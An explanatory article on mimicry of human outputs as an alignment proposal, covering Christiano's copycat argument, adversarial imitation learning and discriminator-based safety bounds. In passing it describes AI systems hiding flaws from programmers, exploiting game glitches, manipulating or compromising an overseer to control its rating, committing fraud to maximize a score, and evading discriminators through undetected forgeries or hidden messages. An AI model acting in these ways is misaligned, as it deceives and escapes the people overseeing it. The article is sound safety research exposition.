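# Mimicry of human outputs as an alignment proposal, 2015 to 2017

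## Background: the fear of maximizers and the tools for learning from demonstrations

In AI alignment, mimicry means training a system to produce the outputs a particular human would produce, without giving it a goal of its own in the world. Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what the people who run them intend. Between 2015 and 2017, a small group of writers asked whether mimicry could solve that problem for systems far more capable than any that then existed. The main contributors were Paul Christiano, a doctoral student in computer science at Berkeley when the discussion began, and Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California. The question remains in dispute. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) reply to six published arguments that an advanced imitator of humans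 could cause human extinction, and trace one of them to Christiano.

Interest in mimicking people grew out of a worry about the opposite approach, maximization, which means choosing whichever action scores highest on some measure, however unusual the action.

### Why a capable maximizer seemed dangerous

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2016 MIRI research agenda by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, illustrates the worry with a medical example. A team asks an advanced system for plans to find a cure for Parkinson's disease. The system might propose renting computers and searching broadly through possible remedies, which the team would approve. It might instead propose building many robotic laboratories that would run experiments quickly but seriously harm the biosphere. Both plans serve the stated aim, and if the laboratories would find the cure sooner, a system that ranks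 plans by speed alone will rank them first.

Taylor and colleagues report that simple attempts to write the missing conditions into the objective, the function that scores how well the system has done, usually yield functions that reward something nobody intended. They quote an explanation that the computer scientist Stuart Russell gave in 2014. If an outcome has n variables and the objective depends on only k of them, an optimizer will often push the other variables to extreme values, because even the smallest gain on those k variables raises the score, however much is lost on the rest. If people care about one of the neglected variables, the highest-scoring plan may be terrible. Even with a modest goal, such as making exactly 1,000 paperclips, a maximizer could use every resource it can reach to make sure the count is right.

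Greater ability makes this worse. Taylor and colleagues describe a program that learns to play a video game and gets its reward from the score. While the program is weak, it improves its score by playing the game as its designers intended. Once it is strong enough to find a glitch that yields huge scores, it exploits the glitch and ignores the rest of the game.

Outside a game the loopholes matter more, because almost any goal gives a system reasons to keep running, to gather resources and to stop people from changing the goal. Russell made this point, as Steve Omohundro had in 2008. A system that could represent its programmers' beliefs would have a reason to hide a flaw in its objective, because the programmers would correct the flaw if they noticed it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out many such cases in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to the *Timeline of AI safety*, the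 subject began to draw more mainstream attention that year.

In 2016 this was mostly an argument about systems that nobody had built. Taylor and colleagues could point to a small demonstration of glitch-hunting, a 2013 program by Tom Murphy that played Super Mario Bros., but they called it a fairly weak learner and reasoned about stronger systems. They considered a safety method unsatisfactory in the long term if it worked only because the system had not yet discovered some fact or strategy. The guarantees they had in mind were of the kind "after a certain period, the system makes zero significant mistakes", and proposals for mimicry had to meet that standard too.

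### Ways of teaching a machine a task

The tools in this debate come from machine learning, and most of them concern an agent, which is a system that receives observations and responds with actions. Its policy is the rule that maps observations to actions. Training changes the policy to improve performance on the objective.

In reinforcement learning, the environment returns a number, the reward, after each action, and training adjusts the policy to maximize the total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less. Somebody has to supply that reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. The reward has to be a function of the robot's sensors, and nobody knows how to write a suitable one. A simple substitute will often produce behaviour that scores well but satisfies no one.

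In imitation learning, a human demonstrator performs a task, and training adjusts the imitator's policy, without using a reward, until its outputs resemble the demonstrator's. Only a small minority of researchers described their work this way in 2016, but Christiano (2016) argued in *How common is imitation?*, a note of 4 February, that the practice was a dominant one under other names. Image recognition systems copy the people who labelled the images, translation systems copy human translators, and voice transcription systems copy human transcribers. He named reinforcement learning and game-playing programs as the main exceptions, though he also cited a recent program that learned Go by copying expert players.

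Taylor and colleagues similarly observed that much of supervised learning, which trains a model on inputs paired with correct answers, amounts to copying how humans label things. Mimicry therefore required no exotic new method. This was weaker evidence that mimicry would work on hard tasks, because a label on a photograph is much simpler to copy than an engineer's design for a jet engine. Christiano expected trouble as tasks grew harder. He thought these techniques might stop working, in which case developers would replace or supplement them, but he did not expect them to become dangerous.

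Inverse reinforcement learning also starts from demonstrations, but it infers the reward function the demonstrator seems to be maximizing and then trains a policy on that function. Andrew Ng and Russell introduced the method in 2000. Pieter Abbeel and Ng applied it in 2004 to what they called apprenticeship learning, and later systems of this kind flew helicopters autonomously as well as human pilots do. The method's weakness is that it assumes people act to maximize some reward, when, as Taylor and colleagues put it, humans are often "irrational, ill-informed, incompetent, and immoral".

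Although the method speaks of rewards, the 2004 version is closer to copying than to maximizing, as Christiano, in *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, pointed out. Abbeel and Ng's procedure goes round a loop:

1. One component finds a scoring rule that separates the expert's behaviour from every strategy the learner has tried so far.
2. The learner searches for a new strategy that this rule scores as the expert's.
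3. The first component looks for a new rule that separates the expert from the enlarged set of strategies, and so on until no rule can.

Abbeel and Ng call the scoring rule a reward function but stress that it need not match what the expert wants. It serves to detect differences between the learner's behavior and the expert's. The learner therefore never outperforms the expert, and it reproduces every quirk of the demonstration that a linear scoring rule can capture. Christiano took this as proof that a system can use reward-based algorithms internally and still have imitation as its aim. This matters for later arguments that an imitator has "no goal of its own," because the phrase describes what the imitator is trained to do and leaves open how it computes.

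Generative adversarial training sets up a similar contest between neural networks. In *Generative Adversarial Nets*, Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) train two networks at once. A generator turns random noise into samples, such as images, and a discriminator estimates the probability that a given sample came from the real data rather than the generator. Training rewards the discriminator for correct guesses and the generator for causing wrong ones. The paper compares the generator to a gang of counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police, with each side's progress forcing the other to improve. Given unlimited capacity, the contest has a single end point, at which the generator reproduces the real data's distribution and the discriminator gives every sample a probability of one half.

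If the real data given to a generative adversarial network are a person's outputs, the generator learns to imitate that person. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a talk at the 2016 EA Global conference, explains this to a general audience using the example of pictures a human would draw. The method gave writers of the period a training signal for "behave like this person" that nobody had to write by hand, which they had previously lacked. Goodfellow and colleagues had tried it on handwritten digits, faces and small photographs, so extending it to a person's professional work was still a conjecture.

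In approval-direction, another of Christiano's proposals, a human overseer judges actions instead of demonstrating them, and the system takes the action that the overseer would rate highest. This is still maximization, with the rating as the objective, and much of the case for and against it depends on how well the overseer can assess what the system does.

Christiano and colleagues turned human judgement into a practical training method in June 2017. A person watches two clips of an agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A neural network, the reward predictor, learns to forecast those choices. If R₁ and R₂ are the rewards that it predicts for the two clips, each summed over the length of the clip, then the predicted probability that the person prefers the first is

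exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

Similarly, the gap between two chess players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. The agent trains by ordinary reinforcement learning to maximize the predicted reward, while the person judges new clips of its behaviour and the predictor keeps learning. Between fifteen minutes and five hours of a non-expert's time was enough for most of the Atari games and simulated robot tasks tested, and about an hour was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. People had to judge less than 1 per cent of the agent's interactions with its environment.

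The paper argues against relying on demonstrations because people can recognise good performance in tasks they cannot perform. Nobody can show a machine how to move a body with many joints and a very non-human shape, but anyone can tell whether it has done a backflip. Christiano and his co-authors thus published a limit on learning by copying in the same month that they made learning from judgements work at scale.

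### The people and the dates

Christiano published most of his side of the discussion on *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, with a grant from the Future of Life Institute, an organisation founded in 2014 that works on risks from powerful technologies. The blog began on Medium, and copies later went up on Arbital, a site for explanatory writing, where the index lists 41 posts. Christiano belonged to Berkeley's theory of computing group in May 2015, when Open Philanthropy spoke with him (*A conversation with Paul Christiano, May 2, 2015*, 2015). He finished his doctorate in 2017. According to Filan's (2021) introduction to an interview with him, he did alignment research at OpenAI and came to run its language model team.

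Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Its 2014 research agenda dealt largely with the abstract theory of reasoning and decision-making. Taylor, Yudkowsky, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch wrote the 2016 agenda on a different assumption, that future systems might well look like more powerful versions of present-day machine learning. On that assumption, imitation learning and adversarial training were worth studying for safety, and "robust human imitation" was one of the agenda's eight topics.

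Christiano's blog and the agenda are not independent. Taylor and colleagues thank Christiano for seeding many of the agenda's ideas, single out human imitation as a problem he strongly influenced, and cite Christiano (2015), *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, so agreement between the blog and the agenda is weaker evidence than agreement between two groups who had reached the same view separately. Christiano observed that many AI safety researchers had shown little interest in mimicry because a copy of a human seemed unable to exceed human level. He thought this objection was plausible but not quite right.

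| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2014 | Goodfellow and colleagues introduce generative adversarial training |
| 19 September 2015 | Christiano posts *Mimicry and meeting halfway* |
| February 2016 | The blog's index is on Arbital by the 2nd; Christiano's "How common is imitation?" follows on the 4th |
| 30 May 2016 | Christiano posts "The reward engineering problem", on how to score a system so that a high score means good behaviour |
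| 2016 | Taylor and colleagues publish the MIRI agenda |
| June 2017 | Christiano and colleagues publish their method for learning from human preferences |
| Undated in the blog's index | Christiano's "Against mimicry", which the index lists directly before "Mimicry and meeting halfway" |

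## The argument that a copy of a person is safe

The simplest form of mimicry in Christiano's writing is an agent he called a "copycat", which predicts what its user would do in its situation and then does that. In *Against mimicry* he judged the copycat more sensible than it first appears but seriously flawed. He still thought direct imitation was worth trying to repair.

The definition has a gap, since no person is in the situation of a computer program. Christiano filled it by imagining that the user operates the AI by remote control. The user still acts in their own interest, but everything they do has the same format as the AI's outputs, such as text in the same window or commands to the same robotic arm. The copycat has to predict the user's outputs. The question "What would I do in its place?" then has a factual answer, because someone could hand the user the controls and record what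 happens.

### Four premises

Christiano summed up the copycat's main advantage in a phrase: it "never does anything you wouldn't do". Written out, the argument has four premises:

1. The system outputs what it predicts the person would do.
2. The person would not cause a catastrophe.
3. The prediction is accurate in the situations that arise.
4. The system affects the world only through that output.

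These premises imply that the system will not cause a catastrophe. Its output is what the person would have done (premises 1 and 3). That output is not catastrophic (premise 2), and nothing else the system does can affect the world (premise 4). Christiano thought a user could be quite confident that a copycat would not scheme to take over the world, unless the user would do so in its place. He also valued how simple and robust this reasoning is.

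Cohen and Hutter gave a shorter version in 2025, limited to the worst case. They argued that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people who did would accept human extinction. A system that took control and then let humanity die out would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of any human, whereas an advanced imitator will probably imitate well. The historical point is weaker than it looks because nobody has been able to take such control, so history is a poor guide to what a person with that ability would do. The argument depends mostly on the claim about extinction, which does not rely on history in this way.

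Yudkowsky, a critic of Christiano's wider programme, accepts in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* that an exact imitation of a human, if anyone could construct one, would have the same alignment properties as the human. He denies that this holds for a reinforcement learner that maximizes a human's approval. He also thinks that perfect imitation would take a great deal of resources. The dispute is therefore about the argument's premises, and critics object to each on different grounds.

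Objections to premise 1, that the system outputs its prediction of the person, concern what training produces. Because training checks outputs, a system could match a person's past outputs even if they come from an inner optimizer, a goal-seeking process inside the system with some other aim. David Krueger's *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* similarly argues that a system trained to imitate human decisions might learn to plan, but not quite as humans do.

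Premise 2, that the person would not cause a catastrophe, is open to doubt. A copy of a fraudster will commit fraud, and a decent person might behave differently with far more speed or power than anyone has had. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), Bengio, Richardson and colleagues argue that training on human writing plausibly teaches a model to imitate human drives such as self-preservation, without anyone having chosen them. Cohen is also an author of that paper, and the two positions are compatible. The extinction argument is about accurate imitation of humans, while the paper is about human-like drives combined with superhuman capabilities, and about later training that rewards a model for its effect on the people who judge it. The paper's concern is also with models that learn from writing in bulk, whereas a copycat has one user, whom its developers could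 choose with care.

The accuracy premise fails if the system cannot do what the person does. Christiano's post gives the example of a block-stacking robot that can copy only the human's failures. The premise also fails if the system meets situations unlike any in its training. How much accuracy is enough depends on the errors, and a copy that misspells a donor's name in one fundraising letter out of a hundred is only a nuisance. Anyone who expects a catastrophe has to explain why the errors would be large and harmful, since even a crude model of people can predict that a fundraiser will not poison the water supply.

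An objector can challenge premise 4, that the system affects the world only through its output, by pointing to side channels, which are unintended physical effects of a computation. Cohen and Hutter concede that certain computations might push a machine outside its hardware specifications and so affect its surroundings. They reply that there would have to be a first time. Engineers build computers so that such effects very rarely occur by accident. Until one did, a process inside the imitator would never have seen its own activity change the outside world, so it would have no reason to look for a way to change it.

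A subtler problem is that a copycat's actions change what happens next. If developers train later versions on the results, they may end up selecting outputs for their consequences. Bengio and colleagues distinguish honest prediction of agents from being an agent that makes predictions in order to influence outcomes. To get honest prediction without such an agent, they propose a training process in which the model's deployed outputs never generate its training signal. A developer who relies on premise 4 needs some safeguard of this kind, because an output that the system has chosen for its effects is no longer simply a forecast of what the person would do.

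### A copy and a maximizer on the same task

Suppose a hospital gives an AI an email account and a phone line to raise money for a new ward. If the AI is a copy of the hospital's fundraiser, it writes to past donors, applies for grants and calls local businesses. It flatters people about as much as the fundraiser would and gives up on a reluctant donor at about the same point. If the AI is a maximizer whose score is money received, it compares every action it can think of by how much money each would bring in. These actions include honest appeals, but also forged invoices, blackmail and theft from other charities' accounts.

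Let π(a) be the probability that the fundraiser would take action a in the present situation, and let V(a) be the money that a would bring in. An accurate copy takes action a with probability π(a), regardless of V(a). The maximizer takes the action with the largest V(a), however unlikely the fundraiser would be to take it. If the most lucrative action is a fraud that the fundraiser would commit one time in a billion, the copy will commit it equally rarely, but the maximizer will commit it at the first opportunity. Greater ability widens this difference because it helps the maximizer find more lucrative frauds but makes the copy more like the fundraiser.

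Approval-direction keeps the maximizer's search but brings different dangers. Christiano warned in *In defense of maximization* that the top-rated action might be one the overseer is bound to misunderstand, or an argument that exploits human weaknesses. In an extreme case, merely viewing the proposal might compromise the overseer's computer and give the system control of the rating. He did not think these dangers ruled out the approach, partly because the overseer could consult other AI systems of similar power. But he said he would feel more comfortable with systems that do not apply their ingenuity to exploiting their users.

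A copy still involves optimization, because the fundraiser plans and persuades, and a good copy's letters will be persuasive too. But the copy adds no search for results beyond what the person would have done. Christiano made this point about the more elaborate scheme in *Mimicry and meeting halfway*. In that scheme, all of the optimization occurs in the human's decisions about how to do the task, and he thought this made a carefully engineered catastrophe much less likely.

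### Objections that Christiano answered himself

*Against mimicry* takes up three objections that Christiano thought less serious than they seem. One concerns what it means to be "in the AI's situation". Remote control settles which outputs the copycat should predict, but the user may still have information that the AI lacks. Christiano answers that the system predicts the user's behaviour from the sensor readings it does have. If the fundraiser lowers a request when a donor sighs, and the copycat sees only a transcript, it can learn how often the fundraiser lowers the request at that point in such calls. It will then sometimes lower the request for a donor who did not sigh. The prediction problem is still well defined, but the system performs somewhat worse.

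Another objection is that the human may not be good at the task. When Christiano wrote, robotic control systems already routinely did things that a person steering the robot by hand would find very difficult, and he expected the gap to grow. He suspected the imitator could instead copy a person who has AI help. For example, one system might handle basic motions while the human combines them to produce training data for a second system.

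The remaining objection is that predicting a human is a very roundabout way to solve the problems that the human is solving. If a hospital wants a fundraising plan, it seems wasteful to model a fundraiser's mind when a program could look for a good plan directly. Christiano replied that a predictor can use any algorithm that improves its predictions, and a planning algorithm may be one of them. Such a predictor could work as follows:

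1. It infers from past behaviour what the fundraiser is trying to achieve.
2. It runs a planning algorithm to find good ways of achieving that.
3. It corrects the results for what it knows about this fundraiser, who overlooks some options and refuses others.
4. It outputs the plan that the fundraiser would most probably choose.

The planner proposes candidates here, but the system is still judged by how closely its output matches the fundraiser's actual choice. If the planner suggests a brilliant but dishonest campaign, outputting it makes the system less accurate, because the fundraiser would not have chosen it.

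Christiano defended the same division of labour at more length in *Learn policies or goals?*. The post is about approval-direction, but he described its basic point as more general. He was answering researchers who thought that learning a person's goals was easier and more powerful than learning good policies directly. They argued that the simplest description of a policy is often a goal together with a model of the world, and that data about human goals is plentiful while expert demonstrations are expensive.

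In reply he asked the reader to imagine having to win the approval of an alien overseer. One simple strategy is to watch the aliens, use inverse reinforcement learning to work out what they value, and help them get it. An approval-seeking system can do the same, so in the long run it should do about as well as one that pursues inferred goals directly. It also needs little expensive feedback, only enough to confirm a few hypotheses such as "the overseer takes actions that lead to desired outcomes", because it can learn what those outcomes are from ordinary observation of people. Its advantage over the direct approach is that it treats the inferred goal as an approximation, so it can depart from that goal when it predicts that its users would object to the result.

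This reply makes the copycat more practical, but it also makes the argument rely more on the accuracy premise. A predictor with a powerful planner but a mediocre model of the fundraiser's aims could output a very effective plan for the wrong aim. Without the planner, its mistakes would more often be merely clumsy.

### Conservative and liberal copying

In *Elaborations on apprenticeship learning*, Christiano contrasted two views of how closely a learner should follow its expert. A conservative learner tries to do at least as well as the expert according to every preference function in some large class. A liberal learner tries to work out the expert's actual goals and pursue them.

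The conservative rule sounds as if it leaves room for improvement, but in practice it leaves very little. Let U be a preference function, which assigns a score to a course of behaviour, and let E_π[U] and E_H[U] be the average scores of the learner and the human expert. The rule is

E_π[U] ≥ E_H[U] for every U in the class.

Suppose U counts the letters sent to donors, and the class also contains its opposite, −U, which favours fewer letters. To do at least as well as the expert on both, the learner must send the same number on average. Each such pair requires the learner to match the expert on one more feature of its behaviour, so a sufficiently varied class, as Christiano put it, effectively forces the learner to imitate the expert closely. The developers don't have to decide which preference is right, because the guarantee covers every preference in the class.

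That guarantee is easiest to get for complete stretches of behaviour. In a board game, a classifier may easily learn to distinguish winning sequences of moves from losing ones but still be unable to distinguish good single moves from bad ones, because a move's value depends on everything that follows. A learner that copies one move at a time could then play badly without the classifier detecting it. Christiano suggested training on "justified actions", in which each step comes with an explanation of why it is desirable, but expected this to require more elaborate training data.

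Liberal copying needs a prior over possible preferences and a model of the expert's constraints and mental limits. The learner uses the demonstrations to update the prior, then chooses a policy that does well across the preferences that remain plausible, for instance by averaging over them. That policy may be unlike anything the expert did. It can therefore exceed human performance, but it depends on inferring correctly why the expert acted as they did. If the fundraiser stops writing letters at six o'clock, the reason could be tiredness, a wish to go home, a belief that donors ignore evening mail, or a wish to leave donors in peace. The system will write all night if it infers tiredness, but not if it infers concern for the donors.

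Standard goal inference offers little help with such cases because, as Christiano observed in a post on the subject, it gives no guidance about how to separate the good part of human decisions from the bad part. He thought researchers should pay particular attention to modelling human mistakes, and to what happens when a system looks for a better policy than the one it is learning from. An intermediate design might, for example, guarantee good expected performance under every model in a large class of models of the expert's preferences and limitations. Christiano used the conservative version in his own discussion because he was not willing to trust value inference to judge behaviour wildly different from the expert's. The drawback of this version is that a human must first be able to perform the task in substantially the same way as the AI.

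### Failing by falling behind

In *Elaborations on apprenticeship learning*, Christiano wrote that for most approaches to controlling AI, the difficulty is to keep a system behaving as intended while its capabilities grow, whereas for apprenticeship learning it is to achieve the best possible performance. A learner that fails to produce the desired behaviour is still unlikely to pursue an adversarial goal. He expected the imitator to fail by doing the job badly, or by being unable to do it at all, while a system that aims directly at the result does it well.

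In *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, Christiano attributed this problem to the difficulty of learning to imitate, which is often harder than accomplishing the goal by other means. A robot might reach a high score in a video game long before it could reproduce a human player's movements. He found this reassuring because developers notice poor performance and have every reason to work on it, whereas a failure that stayed hidden until a system was powerful would be much worse. Developers were already working on the problem, and he did not expect it to change fundamentally as AI systems improved.

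A copy that fails harmlessly can still lead to dangerous systems, because a developer whose copy falls behind will use something else, which may be dangerous. In *Against mimicry*, Christiano called a return to maximization the sensible response to the copycat's defects, and the only one that anybody really understood. He also withdrew the guarantee that a copy "never does anything you wouldn't do", because a system that cannot match a person exactly has to approximate, and its behaviour then depends on how it approximates. This is compatible with his view that an adversarial goal is unlikely, but that view is weaker than the proof that the four premises seemed to offer.

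Developers have since kept the predictor and added maximization on top of it, which fits the prediction about performance. According to *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025), all current cutting-edge language models are reinforcement learners penalized for straying from a purely predictive model. The misbehaviour of present-day models is poor evidence about whether a pure copy fails safely, since reinforcement learning may have caused it.

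## Being indistinguishable from a human as a safety criterion

The argument that a copy of a person is safe depends on the copy being accurate, so its accuracy has to be measured. Nobody can list in advance every way a machine fundraiser might differ from the human one. In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Christiano proposed using a discriminator, which tries to tell the machine's outputs from the human's. If the best possible discriminator can only guess, the two have the same distribution. In practice, the discriminator is never perfect and its performance never falls exactly to chance, so the value of the criterion depends on how much of the safety argument still holds when both conditions are met only approximately.

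### Training against a discriminator

Let x be one output, which could be a single email or a whole day's work. The human produces x with probability p_H(x) and the imitator produces it with probability p_A(x). The discriminator returns D(x), its estimate of the probability that x came from the human. Training goes round a loop:

1. Developers collect a batch of the human's outputs and an equal batch of the imitator's.
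2. They adjust the discriminator so that D(x) rises on the human's outputs and falls on the imitator's.
3. The imitator produces a new batch, and they adjust it so that D(x) rises on what it produces.
4. They go back to the start with the slightly better imitator.

Goodfellow and colleagues allowed for several discriminator updates per imitator update, but used one in their experiments because that was cheapest. Both kinds of update act on a single quantity,

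V = E_H[log D(x)] + E_A[log(1 − D(x))],

where E_H and E_A are averages over the human's and the imitator's outputs. The discriminator's updates push V up and the imitator's push it down.

To find the best discriminator, hold the imitator fixed and look at one output. It contributes p_H(x) log D(x) + p_A(x) log(1 − D(x)) to V. Setting the derivative with respect to D(x) to zero gives

D*(x) = p_H(x) / (p_H(x) + p_A(x)).

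An email that the human is three times as likely to write as the imitator gets 0.75, and one that both are equally likely to write gets 0.5. Putting D* back into V shows what the imitator minimises when it faces this discriminator:

V = −log 4 + 2 · JSD(p_H, p_A).

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how far two distributions are from their average. It is at most log 2 and is zero only when the distributions are identical, so the imitator does best by reproducing the human's distribution exactly.

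Goodfellow and colleagues proved that p_A converges to the distribution being imitated if the discriminator reaches its optimum at every round and each update changes p_A directly. In practice, updates change the parameters of a neural network instead, and Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) acknowledges that the convergence results then do not apply. Two practical problems were already known in 2014. Early in training, the discriminator rejects the imitator's outputs with near certainty, which gives the imitator almost no signal for improvement, so Goodfellow and colleagues trained the imitator to maximise log D(x) instead. An imitator that trains too long against an out-of-date discriminator can also end up producing only a few outputs that the discriminator accepts.

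### From guessing to a limit on risk

The safety guarantee uses a different measure of closeness, the total variation distance. This is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one set of outputs:

ε = max over all sets B of |p_A(B) − p_H(B)|.

Suppose a judge receives one output, equally likely to be the human's or the machine's, and answers "machine" whenever the output falls in some set B. The judge is right with probability

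½ p_A(B) + ½ (1 − p_H(B)) = ½ + ½ (p_A(B) − p_H(B)).

The best choice of B makes the last bracket equal to ε, so the best judge is right with probability (1 + ε)/2. Now let B be the set of catastrophic outputs. The same bracket still cannot exceed ε, and therefore

p_A(B) ≤ p_H(B) + ε.

The developers do not have to specify what belongs in B. Unlike a hand-written objective, one number covers fraud, threats and kinds of harm that nobody has thought of.

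The bound limits risk over many emails only if ε is very small. If ε = 0.001, the best judge is right 50.05 per cent of the time. An imitator of a fundraiser who never forges invoices could then send a forged invoice once in every thousand emails and still satisfy the bound. If the forgeries are independent, the chance of at least one in a thousand emails is about 63 per cent, and a million emails would contain a thousand forgeries on average. The bound on the added probability of a forgery grows by ε with each email, so it reaches 1 after a thousand emails and gives no guarantee beyond that. To keep the added risk under 1 per cent over a million emails, ε would have to be 0.00000001, and the best judge's accuracy 50.0000005 per cent.

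A test of average accuracy could not easily establish the weaker figure either. After a million trials, the standard error of a judge's accuracy is 0.05 percentage points, as large as the gap the test is meant to detect. The training signal is just as faint, because the occasional forgery puts the Jensen–Shannon divergence at about 0.05 per cent of its maximum. If developers treated a whole year's correspondence as a single output, ε would limit the risk for the year, but each human example would take a year to collect.

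### Why a bound on the ratio is stronger

Average accuracy hides the forged invoice because the invoice is rare. On that one output, though, the best discriminator is certain, since p_H(x) is zero and D*(x) is therefore zero too. A stronger criterion would look at the worst output instead of the average one. Suppose that for some constant c,

p_A(x) ≤ c · p_H(x) for every x.

Summing this over the catastrophic outputs gives p_A(B) ≤ c · p_H(B), so the imitator's risk is at most c times the human's, with no additive term. If the human would send a catastrophic email at most one time in a trillion in any situation the machine meets, and c is 2, the machine's risk over a million emails is at most two in a million. The equivalent condition on the discriminator is D*(x) ≥ 1/(1 + c). With c = 2, even a perfect discriminator never assigns more than a two-thirds probability that a given output came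 from the machine.

This bound is much harder to verify, because it covers outputs too rare to appear in any sample. It can also weaken over a long plan. A fraud that takes twenty emails, each twice as likely from the machine as from the human, can be about a million times as likely overall, so the developers would need the bound to hold for complete sequences of outputs. Quantilizers, a proposal for limited optimization from the same period, rely on this kind of ratio bound.

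### A discriminator protects only against what it can test

Both bounds assume the best possible judge, and a real discriminator can carry out only some tests. Let F be the set of tests available to it, where a test f gives each output a number. What training then controls is

max over f in F of (E_A[f] − E_H[f]).

If F contains every function with values between 0 and 1, this is the total variation distance. If F is smaller, it protects against a harmful event only when some test in F responds to that event. A discriminator that reads the fundraiser's invoices but cannot look up who owns a bank account has no test for a forged account number, so the imitator can send any number of forged invoices without penalty. Plagiarism and hidden messages, which the 2016 MIRI agenda discusses, are also differences that a discriminator can fail to detect.

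A low score in training is therefore ambiguous. *Deep Latent-Variable Models for Text Generation* (2022) states formally that the imitator minimises only a lower bound on the Jensen–Shannon divergence unless the discriminator is optimal. The true divergence may be much larger than the score the developers see.

A small F is sometimes enough. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) assumes that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as a car's speed or its distance from other cars. F then contains only weighted sums of those features, with a limit on the total size of the weights, and the quantity above becomes the distance between the expert's average features and the learner's. When that distance is small, the learner does almost as well as the expert by any reward in the class, including the expert's real one, which the algorithm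 may never find. In adversarial training terms, the component that finds the scoring rule is the discriminator and the learner is the imitator.

Abbeel and Ng's discriminator trains against all the learner's earlier strategies, and Christiano argued in *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* that his own scheme needs this too. Suppose a fundraiser writes letters on half of all working days and telephones on the other half, and the only feature is the share of days spent on letters:

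- The imitator begins by writing letters every day, a share of 1, and the discriminator learns that a low share indicates the human.
- The imitator switches to telephoning every day, a share of 0. A discriminator that trains only on this new version learns the opposite rule.
- The imitator goes back to letters, and the pair can continue in this way for ever, with the discriminator wrong at every turn.

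No weight on the feature lets the discriminator separate the fundraiser from both versions at once, because a share of one half lies between 0 and 1. The loop stops, and a coin toss between the two versions gives an imitator with the right average. F is so small here that the imitator could toss the coin just once, on 1 January, and still pass. It might then produce nothing but letters all year, which no colleague of the fundraiser would mistake for the original, but the average over many such tosses would still be one half.

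Christiano treated the arrangement as a zero-sum game, in which answering the opponent's last move is generally a bad strategy. A simple remedy is to train against all past strategies with equal weight while rewarding unpredictable play. He added that sufficiently capable learners might find good strategies without going through the rounds, which would matter for powerful systems because human supervision is the expensive part.

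### Adversarial imitation in 2016

Hand-picked features limited this approach to behaviour that those features could describe. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) replaced the weighted sums with a neural network discriminator, which classifies each pair of situation and action as coming from the demonstrator or the copy. The paper compared this method with behavioural cloning, in which a network learns to predict the demonstrator's action one step at a time. In cloning, a small mistake puts the copy in a situation that the demonstrations never covered, where it makes a larger mistake, and the errors compound. The adversarial method avoids this by matching the whole range of situations and actions that the demonstrator passes through.

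They tested nine control tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to making a simulated humanoid run. The demonstrators were programs that reinforcement learning had already trained on each task, so no human was involved. Each demonstration held about 50 situation-action pairs. The smallest sets of demonstrations gave these average scores, where higher is better:

| Task | Demonstrations | Cloning | Adversarial imitation | Demonstrator |
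|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole (balancing a pole) | 1 | 72 | 200 | 200 |
| Hopper (one leg) | 4 | 51 | 3,614 | 3,571 |
| HalfCheetah (running in a plane) | 4 | −494 | 4,516 | 4,463 |
| Walker (two legs) | 4 | 32 | 4,878 | 6,717 |
| Ant (four legs) | 4 | 1,612 | 3,187 | 4,228 |
| Humanoid | 80 | 1,397 | 10,201 | 9,575 |
| Reacher (arm moving to a target) | 4 | −11 | −67 | −4 |

Reacher was the exception, where cloning was still ahead with 18 demonstrations. More data narrowed the gap elsewhere, but cloning never passed 60 per cent of the demonstrator's score on the humanoid, even with 240 demonstrations. Ho and Ermon also tried Abbeel and Ng's class of linear tests, which did worse on Ant than choosing actions at random. Their explanation is that the learner has nothing adequate to copy if no function in the class accounts for the expert's behaviour.

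These scores measure success at the task, which is only indirect evidence of resemblance, since a learner could get the same score with a different gait. The method also needed a lot of practice. For Hopper, it used 25 million situation-action pairs (500 rounds of 50,000), compared with 200 in the four demonstrations. Practice in a simulator is harmless, but a system that practised on real donors would be dealing with them long before anyone could call it indistinguishable from the fundraiser.

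In *Robust Imitation of Diverse Behaviors* (2017), Wang, Merel and colleagues reported another defect. Adversarial imitation learned robust movements from few demonstrations but reproduced only some of the demonstrated behaviours. They recovered the variety by giving the imitator and the discriminator a compact summary of the demonstration to copy. An imitator with this defect could omit rare behaviours that matter for safety, such as stopping to ask a lawyer about a strange bequest.

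### Detecting a copy and inferring a goal

Christiano himself took part in linking the discriminator to inverse reinforcement learning. Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, considered an imitator whose probability p_A(x) for any output is easy to compute. The discriminator can then receive that number instead of having to estimate it, and only the human's side is left to learn. They wrote the human's side as

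p̃(x) = exp(−c(x)) / Z,

where c(x) is a learned cost and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the model of behaviour in maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that people choose costly actions exponentially less often than cheap ones.

With D(x) = p̃(x) / (p̃(x) + p_A(x)), Finn and colleagues proved that training the discriminator changes the cost function in exactly the same way as one established algorithm for inferring costs from demonstrations. The imitator's loss becomes, up to a constant,

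E_A[c(x)] + E_A[log p_A(x)],

which is the average cost minus the entropy, a measure of how spread out the imitator's choices are. Without the entropy term the imitator would always pick the cheapest output, as a maximizer does. With it, the loss is lowest when p_A equals p̃, so the imitator makes costly choices as often as the model expects the human to. Whether a system "infers the person's goal" or "learns to pass as the person" is, in this setting, a choice between two descriptions of one computation. The safety-relevant difference is what the system does with the cost afterwards.

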